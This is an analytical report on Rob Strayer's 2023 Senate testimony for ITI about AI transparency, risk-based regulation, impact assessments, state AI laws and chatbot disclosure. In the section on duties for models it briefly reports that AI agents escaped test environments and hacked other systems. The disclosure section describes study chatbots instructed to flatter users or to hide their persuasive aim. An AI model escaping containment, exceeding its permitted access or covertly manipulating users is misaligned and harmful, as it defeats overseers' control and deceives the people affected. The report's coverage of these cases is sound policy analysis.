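# Rob Strayer's September 2023 Senate testimony on transparency in artificial intelligence

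## The hearing, the witness and the terms used

On September 12, 2023, Rob Strayer testified before a US Senate subcommittee about transparency in artificial intelligence (AI). He spoke for the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association of technology companies, where he was executive vice president of policy. In *Written Testimony of Rob Strayer*, Strayer (2023) asked Congress to limit the government's role to critical risks in specific uses of AI, and to find out what existing law covers before passing anything new. He wanted companies to tell people when an AI system plays a significant part in a decision or interacts with them directly. He also argued for an open technical standard for recording the origin of AI-generated media.

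### The subcommittee and its April letter

The Senate Commerce Committee's Subcommittee on Consumer Protection, Product Safety, and Data Security held the hearing. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, chaired it. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was the ranking member, the subcommittee's senior member from the minority party. According to the official record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the session opened at 2:33 p.m. and ten senators attended, including Maria Cantwell, chair of the full committee.

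In *Opening Statement As Delivered*, Hickenlooper (2023) said the hearing aimed to help Americans understand what AI can and cannot do, reduce its risks to consumers, and raise public trust through transparency. Strayer also treated transparency as a way to build trust, and he added the commercial argument that consumers who trust AI will adopt more of it. *Hickenlooper Chairs Senate Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, the announcement from the Office of Senator John Hickenlooper (2023), gave a further purpose, to identify which uses of AI are beneficial and which are "high-risk". Much of Strayer's testimony concerns that distinction.

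Senator Blackburn said that any regulation must balance safety with preserving an innovative economy, and that China was not slowing down. She and Senator Hickenlooper both wanted a federal privacy law. Senator Cantwell described a scammer who called a family in Pierce County, Washington, used AI to imitate their daughter's voice, and demanded $10,000.

Congress was discussing AI in several places at the time. OpenAI had released ChatGPT the previous November, and Blackburn called the days around the hearing "AI Week on the Hill". On the same afternoon, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing called *Oversight of A.I.* on how to legislate on AI. Tech Policy Press reported that its witnesses included Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and William Dally, chief scientist of the chip maker NVIDIA. The next day Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, held the first of his AI Insight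 Forums, where senators heard from invited executives and other experts. Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, later complained in a written question to Strayer that no small company had taken part in the first forum.

The subcommittee's dealings with ITI on this subject began on April 19, 2023, when Hickenlooper and Blackburn sent a letter about the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), voluntary guidance on managing AI risks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, had published the framework that January. The copy of the letter from the Office of Senator John Hickenlooper (2023) is addressed to the heads of six trade associations: ITI, BSA | The Software Alliance, the Consumer Technology Association, TechNet, the Business Roundtable and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. Hickenlooper, however,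 told the hearing that the letter had gone to tech companies.

The senators put five questions to them:

1. How will members make the AI systems that they offer to consumers safe and transparent?
2. How does the AI RMF fit and support what members already do?
3. What further help could NIST give in the near term?
4. What will members contribute to the case studies, profiles and tutorials in NIST's plans for the framework?
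5. How can companies best help consumers understand and trust the AI in the products they use?

ITI replied to the senators' letter on June 1. Strayer called the reply very detailed, and Hickenlooper said the responses showed how the framework was helping companies build accountability, transparency and fairness into their products. Hickenlooper's conclusion deserves some caution because the senators had asked trade associations about their own members' plans and practices, and did not ask in any of the five questions for evidence that the framework had prevented harm.

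### Strayer and ITI

Strayer came to ITI from government. According to his biography at the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian legal organisation, he has an economics degree from Denison University and a law degree from Vanderbilt. He clerked for a federal appeals court, practised telecommunications law at the firm WilmerHale, and became general counsel of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. He then joined the State Department as Deputy Assistant Secretary for Cyber and International Communications and Information Policy, where he led dozens of talks with foreign governments on cybersecurity and the regulation of the digital economy. In 2018, with the title of ambassador, he led a US delegation of more than 90 people to an International Telecommunication Union conference in Dubai. As might be expected of a former diplomat, he devotes a good deal of his testimony to rival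 countries and international technical standards.

ITI's members make hardware, software, semiconductors and network equipment, or provide cybersecurity, digital and internet services. Some build AI models, and others use AI in their products. Strayer spoke for them openly, with phrases such as "ITI and our members believe", and he told Senator Peter Welch in writing that ITI "primarily represents large technology sector companies". His requests were also ITI's standing position. Oxman, its president and chief executive, repeated several of them in a statement for one of Schumer's forums, where he also cited ITI's reply to the April letter. The testimony is therefore good evidence of what large technology companies would accept from Congress, but Strayer was an interested party on the question of whether such rules would protect consumers.

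Strayer left ITI in 2024. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Rob Strayer*, a speaker biography he supplied, dates his years there from 2020 to 2024 without naming a month. By June 7, 2024, Axios (2024) had reported that Sean Murphy was joining ITI as executive vice president of policy, Strayer's former title. Strayer is now president of the Critical Minerals Forum. CERAWeek's conference biography, *Rob Strayer* (2025), describes the forum as a consortium of miners, processors, users and investors that helps its members make supply deals, with funding from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. The World Economic Forum's more recent *Rob Strayer* lists him in the same post.

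Three other witnesses testified with him. Victoria Espinel was chief executive of BSA | The Software Alliance, which represents companies that make software for businesses. Ramayya Krishnan, a professor of management science and information systems, was dean of Heinz College, Carnegie Mellon University's school of information systems and public policy. Sam Gregory directed WITNESS, an organisation that helps people use video to defend human rights.

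Although Espinel, like Strayer, spoke for a trade association, she urged Congress to pass a law on high-risk uses of AI at once, telling it "Do not wait" (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Krishnan wanted AI developers to have duties that neither association had proposed, including documenting training data in a form that an outside auditor could verify. Gregory wanted legislators to go beyond a risk-based approach and start from people's rights.

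### The four parts of the testimony

Strayer's testimony consists of a written statement, an oral statement, his exchanges with senators during the hearing, and written answers sent afterwards. The ten-page written statement is the fullest account of his case. In it he argues, in order, for investment in research, regulation according to risk, public trust through transparency, wide consultation, and reliance on international standards. In the few minutes he had for his oral statement, he left out investment and spoke about global competition, transparency and accountability. He also said, as he had not in the written statement, that ITI's members were producing model cards, which are short documents on a model's features and limits.

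The written answers came last, while the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act. Six senators had sent Strayer questions, and he answered some more directly than others. Hickenlooper asked whether companies should inform consumers that they are dealing with a generative AI system, and Strayer said yes, where the system could materially deceive them or influence their decisions. Hickenlooper also asked how companies settle disputes between their engineers and their internal review boards about a system. Strayer replied that review processes and the make-up of boards vary by company, but did not say how the disputes are settled. When Cruz asked how small businesses were reacting to the push for AI regulation, Strayer did not cite any small company's view. He repeated his whole answer to Welch about competition in the AI industry and added one sentence warning that haphazard or overly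 broad rules would hurt companies of all sizes, especially small ones.

Part of this material is missing from the online text of the Senate Commerce Committee record (S. Hrg. 118-600). The text breaks off during Gregory's written answers to Welch and resumes partway through Hickenlooper's questions to Strayer. According to the table of contents, the missing pages include Strayer's replies to Amy Klobuchar, Brian Schatz and Ben Ray Lujan, which begin on pages 88 and 89. The online text does include his answers to Welch and Cruz and at least part of his answers to Hickenlooper.

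### A bank, a vendor and a loan-screening system

A hypothetical example can explain the terms that recur throughout the testimony. A bank buys a program from a software vendor. The program reads loan applications and predicts which applicants will repay, and the bank's staff use the predictions to decide whom to refuse. The program is an AI system under the definition that Strayer took from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to pursue objectives that people have set.

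The vendor, which builds the system, is the **developer**, and the bank, which uses it, is the **deployer**. The vendor knows what data went into the program and how well it did in testing. The bank knows who its applicants are, and whether a loan officer reads each file or just accepts the program's decision. Espinel concluded that the law should give developers and deployers different duties, since each knows different things about the system and can take different steps to reduce its risks. Strayer agreed that responsibilities should follow each party's role. A single company can hold both roles, as the bank would if its own engineers wrote the program.

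**Risk-based regulation** means rules whose strictness depends on how much harm a system could do. Strayer wanted lawmakers to judge that harm separately for each use. For example, a bank might use one program to screen loan applications and another to sort its internal mail. A mistake in loan screening can keep a family from getting a house, while a mistake in sorting mail wastes a few minutes. In his view, only the loan program might warrant special rules. In his answers to Cruz, he objected to laws that class a whole technology or economic sector as high-risk. If Congress classed all of banking that way, the bank would have the same duties for its mail sorter as for its loan program.

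An **impact assessment** is a documented review of the harms a system could cause and the steps taken to reduce them. For the loan program, the bank or the vendor would write down what the program is for, which applicants it might wrongly turn away, whether it makes more mistakes about some groups than others, and what an applicant can do about a refusal. Strayer did not dispute that such reviews are useful, and told Welch that ITI's members were committed to carrying them out throughout a system's development and use. The disagreement was over whether the law should require them, and for which systems. Espinel wanted Congress to require impact assessments for high-risk uses. ITI had objected in 2022 to a privacy bill, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, partly because its assessment requirement could have covered all algorithms, including many that are not AI. Cruz thought it extremely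 onerous to require an assessment before anyone may use a model, and compared such assessments to the reviews required under federal environmental law.

The AI RMF offers the bank a way to organise this work. NIST divided the framework into four functions, which FedScoop gives as govern, map, measure and manage. Applied to the loan program, they might run as follows:

- **Govern:** the bank decides who answers for the program and what rules its staff must follow.
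- **Map:** it sets out where in the lending process the program operates and whom a mistake would hurt.
- **Measure:** it tests the program's accuracy, including its accuracy for different groups of applicants.
- **Manage:** it acts on the results, for instance by having a loan officer review every refusal, or by withdrawing the program.

The framework is voluntary, so a bank would not have to do any of this, though it would still have to obey lending and civil-rights law. ITI had helped to develop the framework, and Strayer wanted policymakers to begin by evaluating how companies were adopting it. But ITI had also encouraged the White House to explore writing the AI RMF into federal contracts, which could make it binding on companies that sell to the government. Krishnan went further and asked Congress to require every federal agency to use the framework when designing, buying or running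 an AI system.

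## Strayer's case for regulating specific uses, and the case for requiring more

Strayer argued that the United States led in AI, that its national security depended on keeping that lead, and that overly broad rules could let competitors, including authoritarian states, overtake it. He therefore wanted to limit new law to risky uses that existing law does not cover.

### American leadership and the threat to move abroad

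Strayer supported this opening with statistics of varying quality. In an Accenture survey of 1,500 executives, 84 percent called AI critical to their growth objectives, and 73 percent said they risked going out of business if they could not scale it. Accenture published that study in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, and it measured what executives believed. Strayer also put the worldwide economic benefits of AI at $14 trillion to $25 trillion, citing a June 2023 McKinsey report, but did not say how many years the range covers. He gave no source for his statement that the cost of the computing used to train AI falls by an estimated 70 percent a year.

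That last figure matters most, because Strayer used it to argue that, with open-source models and cheaper training, innovators could move away from countries with "stifling regulations". But cheaper computing does not make a leading model cheap to build if developers respond by using more of it. Senator Welch observed in a written question that generative AI takes so much computing and money that Google, Microsoft and Meta had pulled ahead. Strayer did not dispute this in his reply. Moving also does little to help developers avoid a law that covers everyone who sells in a market. The European Union was writing such a law, and Espinel warned the senators that foreign rules would affect American companies. The threat to leave is a better argument against restricting research inside the United States than against regulating products sold there.

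Senator Moran asked whether the United States could hold rivals back by denying them technology. Huawei had just released a phone with an advanced chip, apparently made in China, despite US export controls. According to the Senate Commerce Committee record, Strayer answered that the United States had to "focus on running faster" and that officials should work with companies to block military uses with the least harm to American research and revenue. He called the chip controls robust and noted that Japan, Taiwan and the Netherlands had cooperated with them. No ally had yet matched the new US limits on investment in China, and he feared that acting alone would push investment into other Western countries.

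### Checking existing law first

Once lawmakers have identified a risky use, Strayer wanted them to carry out what he called a gap analysis, a review of which AI harms existing law covers. Strayer listed the law he would start with:

- **Copyright law**, for the use of protected works as training data and for rights in what AI produces.
- **The Federal Trade Commission Act**, for unfair or deceptive practices.
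- **Product liability**, for physical injuries from products that contain AI.
- **Title VII of the Civil Rights Act and related laws**, for discrimination.
- **Sector privacy laws**, such as the one for health information.
- **The First Amendment and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act**, for AI-generated content and free expression.

At the hearing, Strayer added fraud and criminal law to his list. The list is a fair start, but a law can apply to a harm without giving anyone a remedy for it. Section 230, for example, mostly shields online services from liability for what their users post.

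Strayer himself pointed to one gap, the lack of a general federal privacy law. Senator Blackburn, who thought such a law should be a first step, asked him how ITI's members ranked it against AI legislation. His answer is garbled in the official record, where he appears to say both that privacy law does not need to come first and that it does. Hendrix's transcript is also imperfect, but it suggests he meant that Congress should do both but need not pass a privacy law first. That reading fits his written statement, in which he called privacy legislation a "necessary complement" to any AI law and asked the committee to keep the two separate.

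He did not say who should carry out the gap analysis, or by when. Hickenlooper asked in writing which federal agencies were equipped to implement AI policy, and mentioned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) among others. Strayer replied that several agencies already had enough legal authority. As examples, he listed requests for comment from NIST, the telecommunications agency NTIA and the White House science office, to which ITI had responded. None of those three agencies enforces consumer protection or civil-rights law.

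Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, applied the same test as Strayer. He said that existing law would address the vast majority of concerns about AI, and concluded that agencies would need many more people who understand the technology. Cruz also wanted a full review of existing law before any new duties. Yet he called the FTC's investigation of OpenAI a "clear abuse of authority" and said that policing AI in this way would require new powers from Congress. Strayer had listed the FTC's governing statute among the laws that already cover AI harms. People who accept the gap analysis in principle can evidently disagree about how far a law on his list reaches, and reviewers who count statutes without settling how far each one reaches will find too few gaps.

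### The loan program and the email program

Strayer's example of a low-risk use was predictive text in an email. The table shows his procedure applied to such a program and to the bank's loan-screening program.

| Step | Loan screening | Predictive text |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the harm | The program may refuse people who would have repaid, or refuse one group too often. | The program suggests a clumsy phrase, which the writer can delete. |
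| Check existing law | The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars discrimination in lending and makes lenders give reasons for a refusal. | Consumer protection law covers a vendor that misdescribes the product. |
| Look for a gap | The vendor, which does not lend, may have no duty to test for bias before it sells the program. | No general federal privacy law governs what the vendor does with the messages. |
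| Divide the duties | The vendor documents its data and tests, and the bank monitors actual decisions. | Neither company needs special duties under an AI law. |
| Consult standards | Congress fits any new rule to international standards. | Congress has no new AI rule to fit. |

The procedure handles the email program well. That program's one real problem is privacy, which Strayer would solve with a privacy law. For the loan program, the result depends on the third step. A rejected applicant can complain under existing law, but sees only one decision and cannot tell whether the program refuses similar people more often. Anyone who wants the bank or vendor to look for that pattern in advance will see a large gap, while someone who thinks a right to complain is enough will see none.

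For the last step, Strayer relied on the work of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Their joint committee was drafting ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation should manage its AI systems, which the two bodies published in December 2023. Strayer argued that governments could not implement regulation effectively without specific standards for measuring and evaluating models, and that rules inconsistent with international standards would hurt American companies abroad. He told Blackburn he hoped the European law would also be based on such standards, though the EU had not yet decided whether it would be.

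ISO/IEC 42001 can support a law but not replace one. It covers an organisation's policies, risk assessments and internal reviews, and an outside auditor can certify a company against it. It does not set how accurate a loan program must be or how large a difference between groups is acceptable, so legislators or regulators would still have to decide that.

### Whether the law should require impact assessments

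Espinel shared most of Strayer's premises but told the senators that the voluntary AI RMF was not enough. She asked Congress to make companies set up risk management programs, assess their high-risk uses every year, and certify publicly that they had done so. A use would count as high-risk if it decided whether a person could get housing, a job, credit, education, health care, insurance or entry to a public place.

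Her best example was a program that hospitals used to find patients who needed urgent care. Its designers could not measure future health needs directly, so they had the program predict them from past health-care costs. Black patients had historically had less access to care, which kept their costs down, so the program gave them lower risk scores than equally sick white patients. An assessment that examined why the designers had chosen costs, and compared equally sick patients by race, could have exposed the error before any hospital relied on the scores. Espinel also pointed out that a sound system can go wrong later if it is used on people who differ from those in its training data, which is a reason to repeat the assessment each year.

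Welch asked Strayer about a similar problem, AI tools that detect breast cancer at different rates in Black and white Americans. Strayer replied that bias can enter at any stage of a system's life and that ITI's members were already taking steps against it, including the assessments they were committed to. He asked Congress to keep supporting NIST's work on measuring bias. He did not answer Welch's question about the biggest risks in health care, and he proposed nothing for a company that skips its assessment.

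If ITI's members already carry out assessments, a legal requirement should cost them fairly little and would mainly affect companies that do not. Strayer's alternative depends on reviews that outsiders cannot easily check, including those by companies' internal boards.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made a fuller argument against mandatory audits and assessments in a letter to the subcommittee. He wrote that developers update some systems weekly or even daily, so an assessment could be obsolete before anyone finished it. He also argued that financial auditors can check whether the numbers add up, but there is no agreed measure of the right amount of privacy or safety. Required audits, in his view, would also give opponents of AI several chances to block it. Thierer preferred to judge systems by their results, and to use product recalls, the courts and the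 law on deceptive practices when a system causes proven harm.

Thierer's point about measurement is serious, and NIST's unfinished work on bias supports it. His warning about delay applies more strongly to a scheme in which regulators must approve a system before release, which Espinel did not propose. Under her plan, companies would assess themselves. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another think tank, argued that if a decision can seriously harm someone, the law should treat it the same way whether a person or an algorithm makes it. Under Espinel's plan, a bank that replaced biased loan officers with a fairer program would take on a duty it did not have before. Omaar's argument could equally justify reviewing the loan officers, and it does not account for scale, since a single faulty program can decide every application a bank receives.

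Krishnan wanted more independent evidence. He asked Congress to have NIST develop standards for high-stakes fields such as health care and recruiting, and to require a validation report for each AI system that companies deploy in those fields. He compared this report to a product-safety laboratory's report on an appliance.

Gregory's rights-based framework would protect people by default, without anyone first having to estimate the risk. For example, he told Welch that companies should ask users to opt in before training AI on their personal data, instead of leaving them to opt out. Users would have that choice whether or not a legislator had classed the product as dangerous. The best argument for this approach is that officials may overlook harm to a small group, and WITNESS had seen deepfakes do the most harm to people already at risk. Its weakness as a guide to legislation is that rights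 can conflict, and someone must still decide how much testing each system needs.

### Whether duties should attach to uses or also to models

Strayer took his principle furthest in a written answer to Cruz about foundation models, large general-purpose models on which companies build many applications. Both the European Parliament and the EU's Council of member governments wanted the AI Act to put duties on the developers of these models. ITI held that a foundation model should face the Act's requirements only when someone uses it for a high-risk purpose. But Strayer did want the Act to divide responsibilities so that a company using the model this way could comply.

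A good reason for this position is that a developer cannot foresee every product that others will build on its model. The same model might suggest phrases in an email program and help screen loans. But a bank that builds on another company's model usually cannot inspect the model's training or fix a flaw in it, and the same flaw may reach every other product built on that model. Gregory therefore spoke of a "pipeline of responsibility" that begins with foundation models and continues through app makers to the platforms that spread content.

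Malicious users are harder for Strayer's approach to handle, because a criminal will not carry out a deployer's duties. When Hickenlooper asked how to hold such users accountable, Strayer first pointed to law enforcement and existing law, then said that good risk management would make models more robust and harder to manipulate. That work falls to the developer, and it protects people however the model is used. Strayer also suggested lighter requirements for small businesses and for experiments not meant for commercial release. This would spare a student project, but the damage a model could do does not depend only on its developer's size or commercial plans.

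Congress has not resolved the disagreement. At the hearing, Senator Klobuchar described a bill she was preparing with Senator Thune that would require companies that develop or use AI to identify and reduce its risks, with oversight by the Commerce Department. The senators introduced it in November 2023 as S. 3312. It sorted systems largely by use and required reporting on those that affect access to things like housing, jobs and credit. The Commerce Committee approved the bill in July 2024, but the full Senate never voted on it, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

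The EU chose to regulate both uses and models. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats the assessment of a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, much as Strayer or Espinel would. It also requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, give information to companies that build on them, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Regulating models went against Strayer's principle, but the Act does not apply its high-risk rules to every foundation model, and the duty to inform other companies meets part of his request. In August 2026, The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* that the European Commission had gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models.

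Three American states have moved further from Strayer's approach, with laws that apply to large developers whatever their models are used for. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts its main duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. It already requires published safety frameworks, whistleblower protection, and incident reports within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require frameworks and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours when it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers, a payments news site, described both laws in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time as the RAISE Act. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), called SB 315 the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers,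 starting in 2028.

These laws show what legislators chose, but it is too early to know how much harm they will prevent. Incidents disclosed by the companies themselves are a stronger reason for duties on models. Reuters reported in December 2026 that AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. No bank or other deployer had yet used those agents for a high-risk purpose, so a rule that began with deployment would have come too late.

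Strayer's gap analysis could still have led Congress to regulate models. Computer-crime law punishes a person who breaks into a system but does not specify how a developer should contain an agent during a test, and a careful review might have found that gap. The problem is his earlier step, which would identify risks only in the context of a use. Rules for large developers also have gaps, since they would not cover a biased loan program built on a small model. It would be better to attach duties to both high-risk uses and the most capable models.

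### Federal preemption of state AI laws

In 2023 Strayer asked for a federal privacy law that would preempt, or override, state laws, but his written statement made no such request about AI. By December 2025, as states passed AI laws, ITI wanted a preemptive federal law for AI as well. MLex's *Information Technology Industry Council calls for state AI law preemption, US 'standard'* (2025) quoted Oxman's call for a "clear, preemptive national framework" that would spare businesses fifty sets of rules. ITI's concern about conflicting rules is consistent with Strayer's testimony, but its remedy now requires Congress to legislate. Strayer had favoured federal restraint unless a review found gaps, and that restraint had left the states free to act.

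There have been several attempts to preempt state AI laws. In November 2025, Republican lawmakers were again seeking to block enforcement of these laws (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). In December, President Trump issued an executive order that aimed for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to a commentary from the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026). In March 2026, the White House sent Congress a legislative framework, which did not itself change the law (Morgan Lewis, *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center*, 2026). The technology industry praised the proposal, while lawmakers in states with leading AI laws criticised it (Bloomberg Government, *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules*, 2026).

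In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the draft would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Although the draft would displace state rules, it would still put federal duties on developers, regardless of how anyone used their models.

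Congress had still not passed a general law overriding state AI laws by early December 2026. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported in September that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI development but might not move quickly. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move to preempt state AI laws since December 2025 and argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects differing state laws to survive the November midterm elections, though the new Congress could bring a federal standard.

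## What users should be told about an AI system, and who should tell them

Strayer wanted few new legal duties, but he accepted that companies should tell people about AI systems that affect them. His main reason was that openness would lead people to trust and use AI more, and the resulting sales would pay for further research in AI and related fields such as quantum computing. He made public trust the guiding goal of AI policy, though he noted that transparency is only one way to build it.

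Trust is an incomplete goal for consumer protection, because people can trust a bad product. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) describes trust as calibrated when it matches what AI can reliably do. A notice that a chatbot often gets the refund rules wrong should make customers trust it less. The notice would then have succeeded, even though it would slow the growth in adoption that Strayer hoped for.

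### Strayer's four conditions

Strayer defined transparency as being clear about how companies build an AI system and how it operates and functions. The term covers both disclosure and explainability, which usually means being able to give reasons for a system's outputs. He asked Congress to observe four conditions:

- **Risk:** requirements should be lighter for uses that pose little or no risk, where notices add cost and tell users little of value.
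- **Audience:** regulators, developers and consumers need different information, in different amounts.
- **Plain language:** a notice should briefly explain how the system works, what it can do and where it is known to fail, in words that most people understand.
- **Flexibility:** companies should be able to adapt the information to each use, without revealing source code, sensitive intellectual property or personal data.

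These conditions closely follow principles on AI transparency that ITI published in 2022. Oxman summarizes them as advice to policymakers to consider a requirement's purpose, take a risk-based approach and protect source code.

Strayer argued that publishing source code could expose trade secrets and help attackers manipulate a system. This is a good argument against publication, and a rejected loan applicant would learn little from the code. But in his answers to Cruz, he also objected to laws that let regulators see source code. Regulators can keep the code confidential, and may need it to find out why a system fails. The EU's AI Act lets authorities request the source code of a high-risk system under confidentiality rules, once other ways of checking it have proved insufficient.

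In a footnote, Strayer added that technical details or overly prescriptive disclosures may be inappropriate when companies use AI to limit fraud, spam, or illegal or malicious information. If a bank published the spending patterns that trigger its fraud alerts, thieves would avoid those patterns. The bank could still tell a customer that AI had blocked a payment and explain how to get it released, so the exception need not excuse companies from disclosing that they use AI.

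### Who gives the notice

Strayer wanted the deployer to tell users about the system. He thought the developer's terms of sale should not forbid this, and he supported the two sharing information. In the loan example, the bank would tell applicants about the program, and the vendor's contract could not prevent it from doing so.

This division makes sense because the bank deals with the applicants. But even if a bank is allowed to disclose a program's weaknesses, it can't do so unless it knows them. Oxman acknowledged that deployers often need documentation and tools from developers, who can best describe what a model can and cannot do. In his written statement, Strayer supported such cooperation but did not ask Congress to require it. A bank with too little bargaining power to get this information might therefore be able to tell applicants only that it uses AI.

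### When users should get a notice

Strayer's written statement called for disclosure when AI plays a significant role in a decision or interacts directly with users. His later written answer to Hickenlooper about generative AI, in the Senate Commerce Committee record, tied disclosure to systems that could "materially deceive or influence a user's decision-making". He added that companies should consider whether the system materially affects a person's access to goods and services.

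The table applies both thresholds to four systems.

| System | Written statement | Later written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-service chatbot that negotiates refunds | Notice, because it talks to customers | Notice, because it can influence what a customer accepts |
| Customer-service chatbot that gives opening hours | Notice, because it talks to customers | Probably no notice, unless it poses as a person |
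| Writing assistant that suggests phrases | Notice on a literal reading, though the low risk might excuse it | No notice |
| Loan-screening program | Notice, because it plays a significant role in the decision | Not covered, because the question concerned generative systems |

Hickenlooper had asked only about generative AI, so the later answer need not replace the earlier threshold. For chatbots, however, it is narrower and harder to apply. A company would have to judge in advance whether a conversation could materially influence a customer, but a customer who first asks about opening hours may go on to ask for a refund.

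Espinel and Krishnan favoured a simpler rule. Espinel told senators that consumers should know when they are interacting with an AI service such as a chatbot, and Krishnan called this the first step in building trust. Their rule is better for chatbots because a short notice costs a company very little. But it would not help a loan applicant who never interacts with the screening program, a case that Strayer's written statement covers.

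Krishnan also wanted services such as ChatGPT to ask people to opt in before using their conversations for training. Strayer was less specific, telling Welch that people should have control over the use of their personal data "where reasonable to the context", which could allow a company to train on conversations unless the user objects.

The EU now has a chatbot-notice rule close to the one Espinel and Krishnan favoured. Article 50 of the AI Act became applicable on August 2, 2026, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) note in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. Providers of systems that interact directly with people must ensure that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is already obvious. The provider is usually the developer, so the EU has given the main duty to developers, whereas Strayer wanted them only not to interfere. A developer can build the notice into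 the product once for every company that deploys it.

American states have adopted narrower rules:

- **California** has since 2019 barred companies from using an undisclosed bot to mislead people in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Since January 2026 it has also required companion chatbots, which simulate a social relationship, to identify themselves as AI if a reasonable person could mistake them for a human.
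- **New York** has since November 2025 required companion chatbots to give notice at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours if it continues.
- **Maine** passed a law in 2025 that requires notice when a business's chatbot might mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is a person.
- **Utah**, under 2025 amendments to its AI law, requires businesses to disclose a generative system when a customer clearly asks, with stricter rules for some licensed professions.

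The California and Maine rules resemble the "deceive" half of Strayer's later threshold. None of these state rules requires notice merely because a chatbot might influence a decision.

### Whether disclosure raises trust

Experiments since the hearing give little support to the first step in Strayer's argument. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people consistently had less trust in those who disclosed using AI than in those who did not. More than 5,000 people took part, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Those who disclosed included professors, supervisors and investment funds. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, but it fell further when a third party exposed the use of AI.

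These results concern trust in the person or organisation using AI, so they are relevant to those Strayer calls deployers. A bank that tells customers it uses AI in lending may lose some of their trust to a competitor that doesn't disclose its own use. Voluntary disclosure would then put the more honest bank at a disadvantage, which is a reason for a law that applies to both.

In an experiment from *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, a 2026 follow-up by Schilke and Reimann, 94 participants read a letter in which a warehouse director dismissed a worker. Some learned that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT. Average trust in the director was 2.38 in that group and 2.81 in the other. A replication by the same researchers supported the result, but the experiment tested only a dismissal letter, where readers are especially likely to resent a machine's involvement. The researchers expect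 that the penalty may shrink as AI use becomes routine.

Other studies have found more varied effects. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), machine-learning experts gave research summaries higher ratings for trust and quality when they knew that a language model had been involved, though many of them already favoured disclosure. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared no disclosure, a one-line disclosure and a detailed one in an experiment with 40 news readers. Only the detailed disclosure lowered trust, but readers checked sources more often with either disclosure. Checking sources is a sign of more careful trust, which a trust rating alone would not measure.

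Two larger experiments tested notices on chatbots themselves. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a chatbot, instructed to take their side, about a real personal conflict. A banner stating that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect on trust. A stronger banner warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong lowered trust slightly, but did not reliably make people less sure that they were in the right or more willing to repair the relationship.

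Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults talk briefly with a chatbot that argued for a government policy. They chose 60 policy issues on which an earlier study had found people fairly easy to persuade. Without a notice, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. With a prominent AI label, it rose by 13.1 points, which was practically the same. It rose by only 6.3 points in a third group, which saw the label together with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim.

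The plain label probably failed because it gave people no new information. In every group, 98 or 99 percent knew they had talked to a chatbot. A notice could matter more on the phone, where a caller might mistake a synthetic voice for a person's, but the experiment did not test that.

The result suggests a better use for Strayer's later threshold. If a system could materially influence a decision, users need to know what the company has told it to achieve. For example, a refund chatbot might state that it will offer store credit before cash. Companies may consider these instructions confidential, but a notice can give their purpose without the full text. Disclosure may also reduce trust in the company, as it did for the campaign behind the policy chatbot. People judged the campaign's methods less acceptable after seeing the chatbot's instructions.

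### Model cards and standard labels

Strayer offered model cards as evidence that companies were already being open. He told Blackburn that the cards explain a model's features, limitations and intended uses, and where its data came from. A card for the loan program might contain the following:

- **Features:** it predicts from income, debts and payment history whether an applicant will repay.
- **Intended use:** it ranks personal-loan applications for a loan officer to review, and is unsuitable for mortgages.
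- **Data:** the vendor trained it on ten years of repayment records from three banks.
- **Limits:** the records include few applicants under 25, so its predictions for them are less reliable.

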